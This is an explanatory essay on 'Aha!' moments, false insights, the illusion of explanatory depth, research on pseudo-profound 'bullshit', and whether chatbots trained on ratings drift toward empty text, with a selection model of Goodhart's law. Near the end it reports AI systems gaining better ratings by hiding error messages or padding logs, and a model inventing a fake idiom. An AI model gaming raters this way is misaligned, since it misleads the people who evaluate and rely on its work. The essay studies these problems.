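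Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, extended the method to claims that nobody can prove, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion". They recruited two samples of 1,500 Americans and asked some of them to unscramble the last word of each of 15 claims. People rated the claims from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true).

| Average truth rating | First sample | Second sample |
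|---|---|---|
| No anagram | 5.75 | 6.22 |
| Anagram, without an "Aha!" | 6.35 | 6.52 |
| Anagram, with an "Aha!" | 7.21 | 7.34 |
| Anagram solved, without an "Aha!" | 6.29 | 6.45 |
| Anagram solved, with an "Aha!" | 7.28 | 7.29 |

Claims were rated a little under one point truer on the 12-point scale when solving the anagram came with an "Aha!", an effect size of about 0.24. Solving an anagram without an "Aha!" seems to have added nothing, since the average ratings for unsolved anagrams were 6.45 and 6.69. This counts against the idea that claims seemed truer only because solving the anagram made them easier to process.

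People who did anagrams also gave higher ratings overall than people who only read the claims. Repetition could explain this, because the anagram group saw each claim twice, first with a gap and then complete. Exclusions also weaken the comparison. The researchers dropped anyone who solved none or all of the anagrams, or who had an "Aha!" on every trial or on none, which removed about a third of the anagram group but nobody from the reading group.

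A further experiment tested whether the "Aha!" has to come at the same moment as the claim. One group solved each anagram below the unfinished claim, as before. Another solved it with a hint but no claim, waited ten seconds and then read the claim. In the first group, ratings averaged 7.54 when people had an "Aha!" and 6.60 when they didn't. In the group that waited, the averages were 6.20 and 6.02, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

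Laukkonen and colleagues conclude that an insight affects how people judge a claim only if the two coincide. The result fits this conclusion, but the groups differed in more than the delay. Only the first group could see the unfinished claim, so only they could use a belief about free will to guess the word "illusion". The experiments therefore leave some doubt about how much of the effect the "Aha!" caused. Researchers could settle this by randomly giving people easier or harder versions of the same anagram, so that chance decided who was likely to have an "Aha!".

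### Producing false insights

Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, led people to have "Aha!" moments about wrong answers. In one version, participants studied a list of gardening words, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling". They then saw an anagram of "endanger", arranged to look as much like "gardener" as possible. The two words have the same letters except for one, so it was easy to see the wrong word. Each list also came with three anagrams that weren't designed to mislead.

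The 150 students had false insights on 37% of the trials with a trap and on 7% to 9% of the others. Some of this difference arises because the traps led to more mistakes, and any mistake can come with a false insight. But mistakes on the anagrams with a trap were also more likely to feel like insights. Going by the averages that Grimmer and colleagues report, an "Aha!" accompanied 41% to 48% of the failures to solve these anagrams, compared with 14% to 27% for the others.

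A second experiment separated the two parts of the trap. People had false insights on 24% of trials when they had studied related words and the letters also looked like the wrong answer. The rate was 12% or 7% when only one of these conditions held, depending on which, and 9% when neither did. A wrong answer was most likely to produce an "Aha!" when it fitted both what people had in mind and what they saw, as the Eureka heuristic predicts.

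False insights were slightly weaker than true ones, averaging 5.81 out of 10 compared with 6.12. The gap is too small to help anyone tell them apart, because the strength of one person's insights varies by several points.

False insights do not seem to be limited to careless thinkers. *Thinking style and psychosis proneness do not predict false insights* (Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of 200 people in which false insights were unrelated to faith in intuition, enjoyment of thinking, jumping to conclusions, proneness to psychosis or scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem. A sample of this size would probably reveal a moderate correlation but could miss one of about 0.1, so the result does not show that everyone is equally susceptible.

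*The illusion of insight* (2023) reports that telling people they might be misled did not reduce false insights. Explaining in detail how the anagrams would mislead them reduced false insights but did not eliminate them.

### Ideas that have no answer key

Some problems, such as puzzles, have one correct answer, while others, such as coming up with a good film scene, can have many. *The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds by reanalysing the diaries of 53 professional writers and 45 physicists. Every evening for two weeks, the participants had noted their most creative idea, rated it from 1 to 7 and recorded whether it came with an "Aha!". Six months later they rated the same ideas again.

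| Average creativity rating | At the time | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, ideas with an "Aha!" | 5.07 | 4.59 |
| Writers, other ideas | 3.95 | 4.33 |
| Physicists, ideas with an "Aha!" | 3.98 | 4.45 |
| Physicists, other ideas | 3.16 | 3.80 |

At first, writers rated their "Aha!" ideas 1.12 points higher than their other ideas, but after six months the gap was 0.26. For physicists it shrank much less, from 0.82 to 0.65. McGuinness and colleagues suggest that physicists' problems usually have a definite answer, which their knowledge can help them recognise, while writers have less to check an idea against. In a laboratory study, they also found that when people felt a stronger insight, they rated their own ideas as much more creative, but the increase in objective ratings was much smaller.

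The diaries can't prove that the type of problem made the difference. The writers were on average 15 years older than the physicists, and in both groups the same person gave the first and the later rating. The writers also still rated their "Aha!" ideas slightly higher than their other ideas after six months, so they had been right to prefer them but had overestimated how much better they were.

### The feeling of understanding

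Readers can come away from an explanation feeling that they understand without ever having an "Aha!" moment. *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (Rozenblit and Keil, 2002) studied this feeling by asking people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. People then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, as many discovered that they could not explain how pressing a toilet's handle empties the bowl. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation of one's own understanding the illusion of explanatory depth.

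People seem to be especially overconfident about how things work. Their ratings fell less when Rozenblit and Keil asked about capital cities, and hardly at all for film plots and for procedures such as baking biscuits, so the modesty that follows any hard test doesn't seem to explain the whole drop. One reason may be that people can see many of a device's parts and mistake what they could find out by looking for what they already know. Another may be that they rarely have to explain a lock to anyone, whereas someone who forgets a film's plot notices as soon as they try to retell it.

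An explanation can also seem better because it includes a detail that explains nothing. In *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with a good explanation or a circular one. One finding was that people who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble setting aside their own point of view. The circular one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. Some versions added that brain scans showed activity in a region involved in self-knowledge, which explained nothing more.

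Ordinary readers and students taking a neuroscience course found explanations, especially circular ones, more satisfying when they included the irrelevant sentence, but neuroscience experts did not. Readers without training could still tell good explanations from bad, though the added sentence partly hid the difference.

Other researchers have found the same effect, though it is modest. Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues replicated it in 2015 and found that adding pictures of brains made no further difference. In 2016 Emily Hopkins and colleagues found similar effects in other sciences when an explanation referred to a more fundamental science, such as when a biological explanation mentioned chemistry. This suggests that the effect doesn't depend only on the prestige of brain research. A meta-analysis of 60 experiments by Elizabeth Bennett and Peter McLaughlin (2024) found a small average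 effect that varied a good deal between studies. It was stronger for text than for brain images, and stronger when people rated their satisfaction or understanding than when they gave a verdict as jurors. Irrelevant neuroscience therefore seems to affect people's sense of understanding more than their decisions.

### Clarity as a reason to stop

In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), the philosopher J. D. Trout argues that the feeling of having understood is poor evidence that an explanation is good. On Trout's view, an explanation is good if it accurately describes the causes of what it explains. Trout attributes much of the feeling to hindsight bias, which leads people to overestimate how predictable an event was, and to overconfidence, since people are often more confident in their judgments than their accuracy warrants.

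The philosopher Stephen Grimm replied in 2009 that the feeling might still be reliable in people whose background beliefs are roughly correct. Laukkonen and colleagues place a similar condition on insight. The condition is hard for readers to meet in practice, because people usually look for explanations of things they know little about, where their background beliefs are least likely to be correct.

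In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), C. Thi Nguyen suggests that people use a sense of clarity as a quick way to decide when they have thought enough about a question. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people keep thinking while a matter feels confusing and move on once it feels clear. This usually works, because real understanding does bring clarity. Someone who understands a subject can see how its parts connect and can easily explain new cases.

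However, a person who wants to mislead others can give them this ease without the understanding. A conspiracy theory makes almost any event easy to explain, because its followers can blame the same hidden group each time. Nguyen's other main example is measurement in large institutions. A university ranking reduces many hard questions about education to a number that anyone can compare, and people may stop asking what the number leaves out. A false claim that feels clear is harder to correct than an ordinary mistake, because people see no reason to re-examine it.

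Nguyen's argument rests on the assumption that people stop inquiring when things feel clear. This is plausible, but the experiments on "Aha!" moments do not test it, and some suggest that the feeling encourages people to continue. Students in Danek and Wiley's study who reported a stronger "Aha!" were somewhat more eager to see the next trick, and McGuinness and colleagues think that insight may motivate people to develop their ideas. The two views can both be right, because a student can be eager for the next trick without wanting to check their solution to the last one, and Nguyen's argument is about checking. An experimenter could test the assumption by comparing how often people look up a claim after reading a clear explanation of it and after reading a confusing one.

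### From solving a puzzle to reading a text

Almost all the research on "Aha!" moments concerns people solving problems. *Comparing Aha! Moments in Problem Solving and Generative Ideation* confirms this, and Ormerod and Ross criticise the field for relying on many short trials that each have one unambiguous answer. Someone reading a chatbot's essay has not solved a problem, and there may be no single correct answer to compare the essay with. Evidence from anagrams alone can't show that readers have false insights, or that these insights make them believe a text more.

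A few experiments come closer to ordinary reading. Wiley and Miller cite studies in which people who had failed to solve a problem reported an "Aha!" when they were simply shown the answer. Topolinski and Reber varied the delay between a problem and its solution, and found that people were more inclined to think the solution true when it appeared sooner. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen mention a later study in which the difference between a 50 and a 150 millisecond delay was enough to produce this effect. So people do not have to find an answer themselves for the feeling to arise or for timing to affect what they believe. But unlike many readers, the people in these experiments began with a problem in mind.

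In the anagram experiments, people who failed to solve the anagram and were then shown the answer rated the statement as less true than people who solved it did. A finished text might therefore have less of this effect than a puzzle. But writers can leave their readers something to work out. Warren mentions advertisements on buses and trains that take a moment to understand, and Webb and colleagues suggest that a charismatic speaker could make a speech more convincing by including moments of insight. A chatbot might do something similar by asking a question and delaying the answer, or by describing a common view before overturning it. These are reasonable guesses, but none of the experiments above tested them.

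The evidence about reading is better for the feeling of understanding than for the feeling of insight. Participants in the neuroscience experiments read explanations rather than solving puzzles, and an irrelevant sentence made those explanations more satisfying to them. Wiley and Miller also note that people are much worse at judging how well they have understood a passage than at judging whether they will remember a word. People can test their memory by trying to recall the word, but testing their understanding requires something more demanding, such as explaining the passage without looking at it. Rozenblit and Keil's participants noticed the gaps in their knowledge only when they had to give an explanation.

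## Statements that sound deep and mean nothing

People rated the random sentence about hidden meaning and abstract beauty as moderately profound, although nobody meant anything by it. Psychologists and philosophers call such sentences bullshit, but they disagree about whether the fault lies in the speaker's attitude to the truth, in the text itself, or in the gap between the meaning a text seems to have and the meaning it has. The choice of definition matters because the same sentence can be bullshit under one and not under another, especially when a machine produced it.

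### Three definitions of bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit by the speaker's state of mind. Liars have to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, whereas bullshitters ignore it and choose their words only for their effect. *On bullshit* (Frankfurt, 1988) gives the example of a Fourth of July orator who praises the Founding Fathers in grand terms to seem patriotic, and doesn't much care what the audience believes about American history. Everything in the speech could be true. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy and is fake only because of how it was made.

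On this account, bullshitters also hide their indifference by pretending to inform people. Maes and Schaubroeck, in *Different Kinds and Aspects of Bullshit*, use one of Frankfurt's examples to argue that bullshit requires no pretence. Fania Pascal, who taught Ludwig Wittgenstein Russian, had just had her tonsils out and told him she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein replied in disgust that she didn't know what such a dog feels like. Frankfurt thinks Wittgenstein heard the remark as bullshit. But Pascal was hiding nothing, so if the remark was bullshit, indifference to accuracy must be enough. The remark was also harmless, because nobody expects accuracy from a patient who wants sympathy.

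The political philosopher G. A. Cohen was more concerned with academic writing, where the author may be sincere. In *Deeper into Bullshit*, he calls a text bullshit if it is obscure and nobody can make it clear without turning it into a different claim. One sign of this is that adding "not" makes the text no less plausible. "Hidden meaning does not transform unparalleled abstract beauty" sounds about as good as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty", so nobody can have grasped what either sentence claims.

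This test can't detect every kind of empty text, and Cohen doesn't claim it can. The chatbot's advice that success depends on striking the right balance would pass, because few people would accept that success does *not* depend on it. But the advice is still empty, because no outcome could prove it wrong.

Cohen also quotes the philosopher Michael Otsuka's explanation of how honest academics come to write this way. They are trying to be profound, and when they write a clear sentence, they can see that it isn't. But if nobody can clarify a sentence, nobody can show that it is shallow, so they can go on believing that it is deep. A writer who keeps only the sentences that still seem deep on a second reading will therefore tend to keep the obscure ones without meaning to.

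Pennycook and colleagues also define bullshit by the text itself, but they require the text to imply meaning as well as lack enough of it. A badly garbled assembly manual may be impossible to clarify, but nobody finds it profound, so it would be bullshit in Cohen's sense but not in theirs.

Some sentences seem deep because they have two meanings. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls these "deepities", a term coined by the daughter of the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *Stepping In Contemplative Bullshit* (2013), Dennett gives the example "Love is just a word." If the sentence is about the word "love", it is true but trivial. If it is about love itself, it is false, though it would be astonishing if true. A listener who doesn't separate the two readings thinks the sentence is both true and important. Unlike the random sentences, a deepity can be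 cleared up by asking which reading the speaker means, and then it no longer seems deep.

In the guru effect, readers who already believe an author is wise have a reason to blame themselves when they can't follow a passage, and to keep looking for a meaning worth the effort. Sperber argues in *The Guru Effect* that this can become a runaway process across a whole population. Readers who praise what they haven't understood give other people a reason to trust the author, and those people then approach the next obscure passage with even more faith.

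### One sentence with two speakers

The website that recombines Deepak Chopra's words also produced "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena." Suppose a Buddhist teacher finds this sentence, takes it to mean that contemplating the unity of the world calms passing thoughts, and sincerely repeats it to students. Suppose also that the website happens to print "Sleep restores attention," which is plain and true. The table applies the three definitions to these cases and to Frankfurt's orator.

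| Case | Frankfurt | Cohen | Pennycook and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The website prints "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" | yes, if pretence isn't needed | yes, unless it is usefully suggestive | yes |
| The teacher repeats it in earnest | no | same as for the website | yes, unless it now conveys the teacher's meaning |
| The website prints "Sleep restores attention" | yes, if pretence isn't needed | no | no |
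| The orator makes true statements for applause | yes | no | no |

Under Frankfurt's definition, the same words stop being bullshit when a sincere person repeats them, although students can learn no more from them than before. Cohen avoids this odd result by judging only the text. But he doesn't want to count good poetry, which may be impossible to clarify, as bullshit, so he makes an exception for texts suggestive enough to stimulate worthwhile thought.

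In *Meaning in Gibberish*, Burdge tests this exception on koans, the short and often baffling stories that teachers of Chan Buddhism have used since the eleventh century. In one collection, teachers answer the question "What is Buddha?" with "the very mind is Buddha", "no mind, no Buddha" and "mind is not Buddha", and nothing in the collection suggests that these answers conflict. Since a statement and its negation are equally acceptable, the koans fail Cohen's test. Burdge argues that they are bullshit but still valuable, because they frustrate students into giving up the idea that words can capture what matters.

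Whether or not that is right about Chan, the exception weakens Cohen's claim to be describing only the text. A text is suggestive only to readers with certain interests and training. The sentence about wholeness might stimulate a Buddhist for an hour without interesting an accountant. If suggesting one reading is enough to keep a text from being bullshit, hardly any text is bullshit, so Cohen needs some standard for how many readers must benefit from it and how much.

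### How people rated random sentences

Pennycook and colleagues ran four studies in which people rated statements from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). The researchers called a person's average rating of the empty statements their "bullshit receptivity". They also gave people reasoning tests, including one that tested for common mistakes, such as expecting tails after a run of heads. The last two columns of the table show how scores on that test correlated with ratings of the empty statements and with a measure of sensitivity, explained below. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

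| Study | Participants | Empty statements | Other statements | Reasoning and receptivity | Reasoning and sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 279 students | 2.6 | none | −0.28 | not measured |
| 2 | 187 adults online | 2.46 | Chopra's tweets: 2.77 | −0.34 | not measured |
| 3 | 114 adults online | 2.72 | quotations: 3.05; mundane: 1.44 | −0.33 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 232 adults online | 2.29 | quotations: 3.13 | −0.21 | 0.10 |

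In Study 1, only 18% of the students gave the ten random sentences an average below 2, the rating for "somewhat profound", while 27% gave them an average above 3. Students who gave higher ratings tended to do worse on the Cognitive Reflection Test (a correlation of −0.33) and on a vocabulary test (−0.37). They were also more likely to be religious (0.27) and to take statements such as "A rock lives for a long time" literally (0.31). The strongest of these correlations, with vocabulary, accounts for only about 14% of the variation in ratings.

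Study 2 tested whether the random sentences resemble anything people really write. The researchers picked ten of Chopra's tweets that seemed especially vague, so the tweets don't represent his work as a whole. People rated the tweets somewhat higher than the random sentences, but those who were more impressed by the random sentences strongly tended to be more impressed by the tweets too (a correlation of 0.88). This supports using random sentences as a stand-in for vague writing by real people.

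People who gave high ratings might have found everything profound. Study 3 tested this by adding ten motivational quotations and ten mundane statements, such as "Newborn babies require constant attention." Most people gave the mundane statements the lowest rating, and 46% gave it to all ten. However, 22 people gave them unusually high ratings, and these people also rated the empty statements higher and did worse on the reasoning questions. Some of what looks like a weakness for bullshit is therefore a general tendency to give high ratings.

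The gap between quotations and empty statements was 0.33 points in Study 3 but 0.84 in Study 4. This may be because half of the empty statements in Study 3 were Chopra's tweets, which people in Study 2 had found more profound than random sentences. A vague sentence may also seem deeper next to a remark about newborn babies than next to a good quotation. If so, profundity ratings depend partly on what else the rater has just read.

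The instructions may also have raised the ratings. Participants read that the statements came from "relevant websites" and were asked to think about what each one might mean, which implies that it means something. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that participants may expect statements in a psychology study to make sense, and that people warned about the source might be harder to impress.

### Sensitivity and response bias

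Two people can give random sentences equally high ratings for different reasons. One may not notice that the sentences are meaningless, while the other may call nearly everything profound. Psychologists distinguish these reasons using signal detection theory, which was developed for tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen.

Suppose each statement gives a judge some feeling of depth, and the judge calls the statement profound when the feeling exceeds a threshold $t$. For empty statements, the strength of the feeling follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For meaningful statements, the curve has the same shape but its mean is higher by $d'$ (pronounced "d prime"). The larger $d'$ is, the less the curves overlap and the better the judge can tell the two kinds of statement apart.

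Let $H$ be the proportion of meaningful statements that the judge calls profound, and $F$ the proportion of empty ones. Let $z(p)$ be the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion $p$ of the curve below it, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. It follows from the model that $z(F) = -t$ and $z(H) = d' - t$. Subtracting the first from the second gives sensitivity:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

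Response bias depends on where the threshold lies relative to the midpoint between the two curves, which is $d'/2$. The distance between them is called the criterion:

$$c = t - \frac{d'}{2} = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

A negative criterion means the judge is quick to say "profound", and a positive one means the judge is reluctant to. The table shows four invented judges.

| Judge | Meaningful statements called profound | Empty statements called profound | Difference | $d'$ | $c$ |
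|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| B | 60% | 20% | 40 points | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| C | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 0 | −0.84 |
| D | 95% | 71% | 24 points | 1.09 | −1.10 |

Judges A and B are equally good at telling empty statements from meaningful ones, but A is more willing to call any statement profound. A calls twice as many empty statements profound as B does, so A would seem twice as gullible in a study that used only empty statements. Judge C can't tell the two kinds apart at all.

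Pennycook and colleagues measured sensitivity more simply, by subtracting each person's average rating for the empty statements from their average for the quotations. This correctly gives A and B equal scores, but it would put D well below them because D's ratings are crowded near the top of the scale. The subtraction therefore doesn't fully separate sensitivity from response bias. In Study 3, the resulting score had a correlation of −0.71 with bullshit receptivity, so it was largely the receptivity score reversed.

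The evidence that good reasoners are more sensitive is weak. The correlation was 0.23 in Study 3 but only 0.10 in Study 4, which had twice as many participants, and the lower figure could be due to chance. The correlation was 0.19 among those in Study 4 who didn't already know of Chopra, whose style may be easy to recognise. The two studies' overall results are consistent, given their sizes, and their weighted average is about 0.14, which would account for only 2% of the variation in sensitivity. In Study 4, better reasoners also gave the quotations lower ratings (−0.14), so they rated bullshit lower partly because they were generally reluctant to call things profound.

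The quotations use plain words about rivers and rain, while the random sentences are full of words such as "consciousness" and "infinite". Someone who dislikes spiritual vocabulary could therefore also score as highly sensitive without considering what any of the sentences means. A better test would pair each meaningful statement with an empty one in the same vocabulary, and Pennycook and colleagues recommend matching the two kinds of statement more closely.

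### Names, titles and office jargon

In a later experiment, Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues (2022) showed 10,195 people in 24 countries meaningless passages attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. People found the passages more credible when they were attributed to the scientist, although the difference was smaller among religious people. This supports Sperber's emphasis on trust. But the experiment compared only these two sources, so it doesn't show how credible the passages would have seemed with no name attached.

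In *Bullshit makes the art grow profounder* (2019), Martin Turpin and colleagues gave abstract pictures randomly generated titles, such as "The Deaf Echo". People found the pictures more profound with these titles than with none, but dull titles such as "Canvas 8" didn't have this effect. Neither the pictures nor the titles contain a claim, so people can't have been mistaking falsehood for truth. A vague phrase seems to make something seem deeper by suggesting that there is something to work out.

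Shane Littrell (2026) applied the same method to corporate jargon, asking employees how much business sense they saw in randomly generated management-speak. Employees who were more impressed by it also tended to see their supervisors as more visionary and to do worse on a test of workplace decisions. These correlations don't show that the jargon harmed anyone's judgment.

### Whether readers can find real meaning

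All these experiments assume that the researchers know which statements are empty. *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me* (Dalton, 2016) disputes that assumption. Dalton read "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" to a friend who had studied Tibetan Buddhism for more than a decade. The friend found it interesting, asked who had said it, and kept thinking about it after learning that a computer had. Dalton explains that in Buddhism "phenomena" can refer to the thoughts and emotions that pass through the mind, and that contemplating wholeness can quiet them. On this view, researchers should ask how a sentence affects a reader who spends minutes or months with it, and it doesn't matter whether a sage or a machine wrote it.

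Dalton doesn't defend every sentence, and admits that one about "the quantum soup itself" had no effect. But the objection applies to any measure of sensitivity, because such measures depend on correctly classifying sentences as meaningful or meaningless. If the sentence about wholeness has a real meaning for some readers, their high ratings are not mistakes.

Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2016), in *It's still bullshit*, reply that bullshit is defined by how it is produced, so a sentence written without concern for truth remains bullshit even if a reader finds it profound. They add that their experiments would have made no sense unless some readers found such sentences profound. This answers the complaint about the label by relying on Frankfurt's definition. But their original paper had called such sentences bullshit partly because they lack meaning, and Dalton's friend is a reason to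 doubt that they are always meaningless.

Pennycook and colleagues also found that people rated the quotations higher on average than the random sentences, so random sentences are not as likely to seem meaningful as sentences that someone wrote with a purpose. They then compared the five highest-rated and five lowest-rated random sentences from Study 2. If the highest-rated ones really contained something to discover, good reasoners should be at least as good as other people at discovering it. Instead, good reasoners gave lower ratings to both sets, and the relationship between reasoning and ratings was stronger for the highest-rated sentences (−0.36) than for the lowest-rated ones (−0.23).

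The second result is some evidence against a hidden meaning that only careful readers find. It is not conclusive, since the difference was small: the highest-rated five averaged 2.75 and the lowest-rated five 2.20. People also rated the sentences quickly, whereas Dalton's claim is about long contemplation. Skill at spotting the gambler's fallacy may also have little to do with skill at interpreting a religious text. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that reflective people can find a meaning but realise they supplied it themselves, which seems closer to the truth.

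An experiment with AI-written explanations shows how easily someone can supply a meaning for an odd sentence. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Olsen and Padó (2026) took 200 sentences from five collections that other researchers had compiled as implausible, impossible or nonsensical. They asked two small language models, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, to describe a situation in which each sentence would make sense. Sixteen people then rated sentences from 1 (nonsensical) to 7 (makes sense), first without a description and then with one.

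| Source of the description | Average rating alone | Average rating with the description | Ratings that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 3.87 | 5.33 | 72.7% |
| Llama | 3.85 | 5.38 | 76.4% |

Two people gave "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" the lowest possible rating. With a description, its rating rose to 6. Llama described flashes of lightning that made the figures in a portrait seem to run, and Phi a fantasy world in which storms bring objects to life. Neither model's description helped "The posterity conducts the origin", whose abstract words are closer to those of the random sentences about consciousness.

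The increase may be somewhat exaggerated, because everyone gave the second rating just after the first and could guess the description's purpose. The raters also agreed with each other only slightly. Still, an average rise of about 1.5 points on a 7-point scale is large, and many of the sentences had seemed at least partly sensible at first.

The result partly supports Dalton, since a sentence can seem meaningless only because the reader lacks a context. But it also means that being able to interpret a sentence is much weaker evidence that it meant anything. Llama and Phi gave the thunderstorm sentence two incompatible meanings, and people accepted both. Sometimes a model also invented evidence. One explained "Small bush wins no more" as a common poker expression, though Olsen and Padó could find no trace of it online.

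Dalton's own example shows how to settle the matter. If a sentence has a definite meaning for people who know Buddhism, several of them, asked separately, should explain it in similar ways and reject the same misreadings. If each explains it differently, the sentence prompted their thoughts without conveying one. Koans and poems may be valuable because they do this. But a reader who credits the sentence with their own insight is mistaken, and may trust its source too much the next time.

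### Whether a machine can bullshit

The websites that generate random sentences are jokes, but a chatbot's answers look like attempts to inform people. *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) argues that this makes Frankfurt's term a better description of the model's output than "hallucination", which suggests that the model tries to perceive the world and sometimes fails. The paper defines "soft" bullshit as speech produced without concern for its truth, such as Pascal's remark about the dog. "Hard" bullshit, such as the orator's speech, also involves an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing.

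According to Hicks and colleagues, ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because it is basically designed to write text that resembles human writing, not to report facts. They think it may also produce hard bullshit, because if a program can have anything like intentions, ChatGPT's purpose includes sounding like a person who is trying to tell the truth.

One reply is that calling a language model a bullshitter is a category error. Indifference to the truth is an attitude, and only something capable of caring about the truth can have it. Dice, for example, are not indifferent to the numbers they show. If a language model has no attitudes, it can't bullshit in Frankfurt's sense any more than it can lie, and the label replaces one misleading human comparison with another.

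Hicks and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that a program without a mind could still be a bullshit machine. People would then be the ones indifferent to the truth. For example, a student who hands in a chatbot's essay unread is presenting claims without caring whether they are true. The term can still apply on this account, but whether it does depends on the people involved, so a student who checked every claim in the same essay would not be bullshitting.

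The argument from design also applies less well to current models. Developers now reward many of them for answers that a program can check, so on those tasks a model is more likely to give an answer if that answer is correct. In that limited sense its output is not indifferent to the truth, even if the model cares about nothing. Its output could still be indifferent on subjects where training rewarded only a rater's approval. Researchers can try to measure this, for example with a "Bullshit Index" that compares a model's claims with what it internally treats as likely.

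Frankfurt also observed that people can't avoid bullshitting when they have to talk about things they don't understand, as people in public life often do. A chatbot that must answer every question is in a similar position. Letting it say that it doesn't know would remove one cause of empty answers, whether or not it has a mind.

The dispute hardly arises under Cohen's definition, because a text can be bullshit whether its author was a philosopher, a website or a language model. Cohen recommended criticising the product, "which is visible, and not the process, which is not". A reader can do this by adding a "not" to a chatbot's most profound-sounding sentence and checking whether it sounds less wise.

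## The argument that optimising for felt insight produces empty text

Training on ratings selects text by how people respond to it. Honest academics may do something similar when they keep the sentences that still seem deep on a second reading. The argument that such selection leads to empty text has four premises.

1. Ratings depend partly on features other than truth, such as how insightful a text feels.
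2. A model can produce these features more cheaply than it can produce true and important content.
3. Training on the ratings makes the features more common, at the expense of content.
4. Nothing that happens later corrects the result.

If all four premises are true, a model will drift towards text that impresses people but tells them little, even if nobody intends to mislead anyone. The third premise has a less obvious problem, which is that training on ratings that depend heavily on a text's appeal does not necessarily make the text less true. The effect depends on how appeal and truth are related, as a simple calculation can show.

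### Features that raise ratings and cost little

Raters often can't see everything that matters. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) describes cases where an AI system does tasks on a computer and the rater sees only a log of the output. The system can earn better ratings by hiding error messages, which makes its work look better than it was. If a short log would make the rater underestimate the work, the system can also earn better ratings by filling the log with detail the rater would rather not read. Someone rating an essay can similarly see its conclusion but not whether anyone checked it.

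However, raters who rely on a feeling may still choose the truer text, since ease of reading and an "Aha!" can be reasonable cues to truth. Experimenters could test this for AI writing by varying the truth and the style of the same texts separately and measuring how much each changes the ratings.

The second premise is easy to believe for advice like "strike the right balance between competing priorities", which anyone can write without doing research. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence from science in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers that authors post before peer review) and used word patterns in the abstracts to estimate which ones an AI model had helped to write. They measured the complexity of the writing by the length of its sentences and words. Papers with more complex writing were more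 likely to appear later in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI help, but less likely to if they did. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that complex, polished prose was a rough sign of care because it took effort, and stopped being one when AI made it easy to write. They can't establish the cause, because researchers with weak results may have relied more heavily on AI, which would have made their prose more complex. Either way, complexity no longer helped reviewers find the better papers.

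A critic could reply that true statements are often easy for a language model to produce too. A model that has learned the capital of Chile can write "Santiago" as easily as anything else, and a convincing defence of a wrong answer may take more words. The premise that felt insight is easier to produce than truth is therefore most plausible for content the model doesn't already have, such as a new explanation or a judgment about one person's business. A developer could test it by comparing how much training it takes to raise readers' ratings of insight and experts' ratings of accuracy by the same amount.

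### What selection does to truth

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers with several tasks shift their effort towards the ones their employer can easily measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this result to AI and concludes that some distortion is inevitable whenever an evaluation covers fewer qualities than people care about. But training that distorts a model's writing can still make it more truthful than it was before.

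Suppose a model writes many drafts of an answer. Let $T$ be a draft's true value, meaning how true and important its content is, and let $E$ be any appeal it has for reasons other than truth. The draft's rating is $R = T + E$. All three are measured from their averages, so a draft with $T = 0$ has average true value. Suppose also that $T$ and $E$ follow bell curves and are jointly normal, with standard deviations of 1 and $s$ and a correlation of $r$. If $s = 3$, drafts differ three times as much in appeal as in truth. If $r$ is negative, the more appealing drafts tend to be less true.

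The expected true value of a draft with rating $R$ is then

$$\text{expected } T = R \times \frac{1 + rs}{1 + 2rs + s^2}$$

The top of the fraction is the covariance of truth and rating, which measures how far they rise and fall together. The bottom is the variance of the ratings. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) derives the same fraction for drafts selected for their very high ratings. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

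Now choose the best-rated of 100 drafts. On average, its rating is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so its expected true value is

$$\text{expected } T \text{ of the best-rated} \approx 2.5 \times \frac{1 + rs}{\sqrt{1 + 2rs + s^2}}$$

| Spread of appeal ($s$) | Correlation of appeal and truth ($r$) | Expected truth of the best-rated draft | How often raters prefer the truer of two drafts |
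|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2.5 | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 1.8 | 75% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1.3 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 74% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 60% |
| 3 | −0.33 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 44% |

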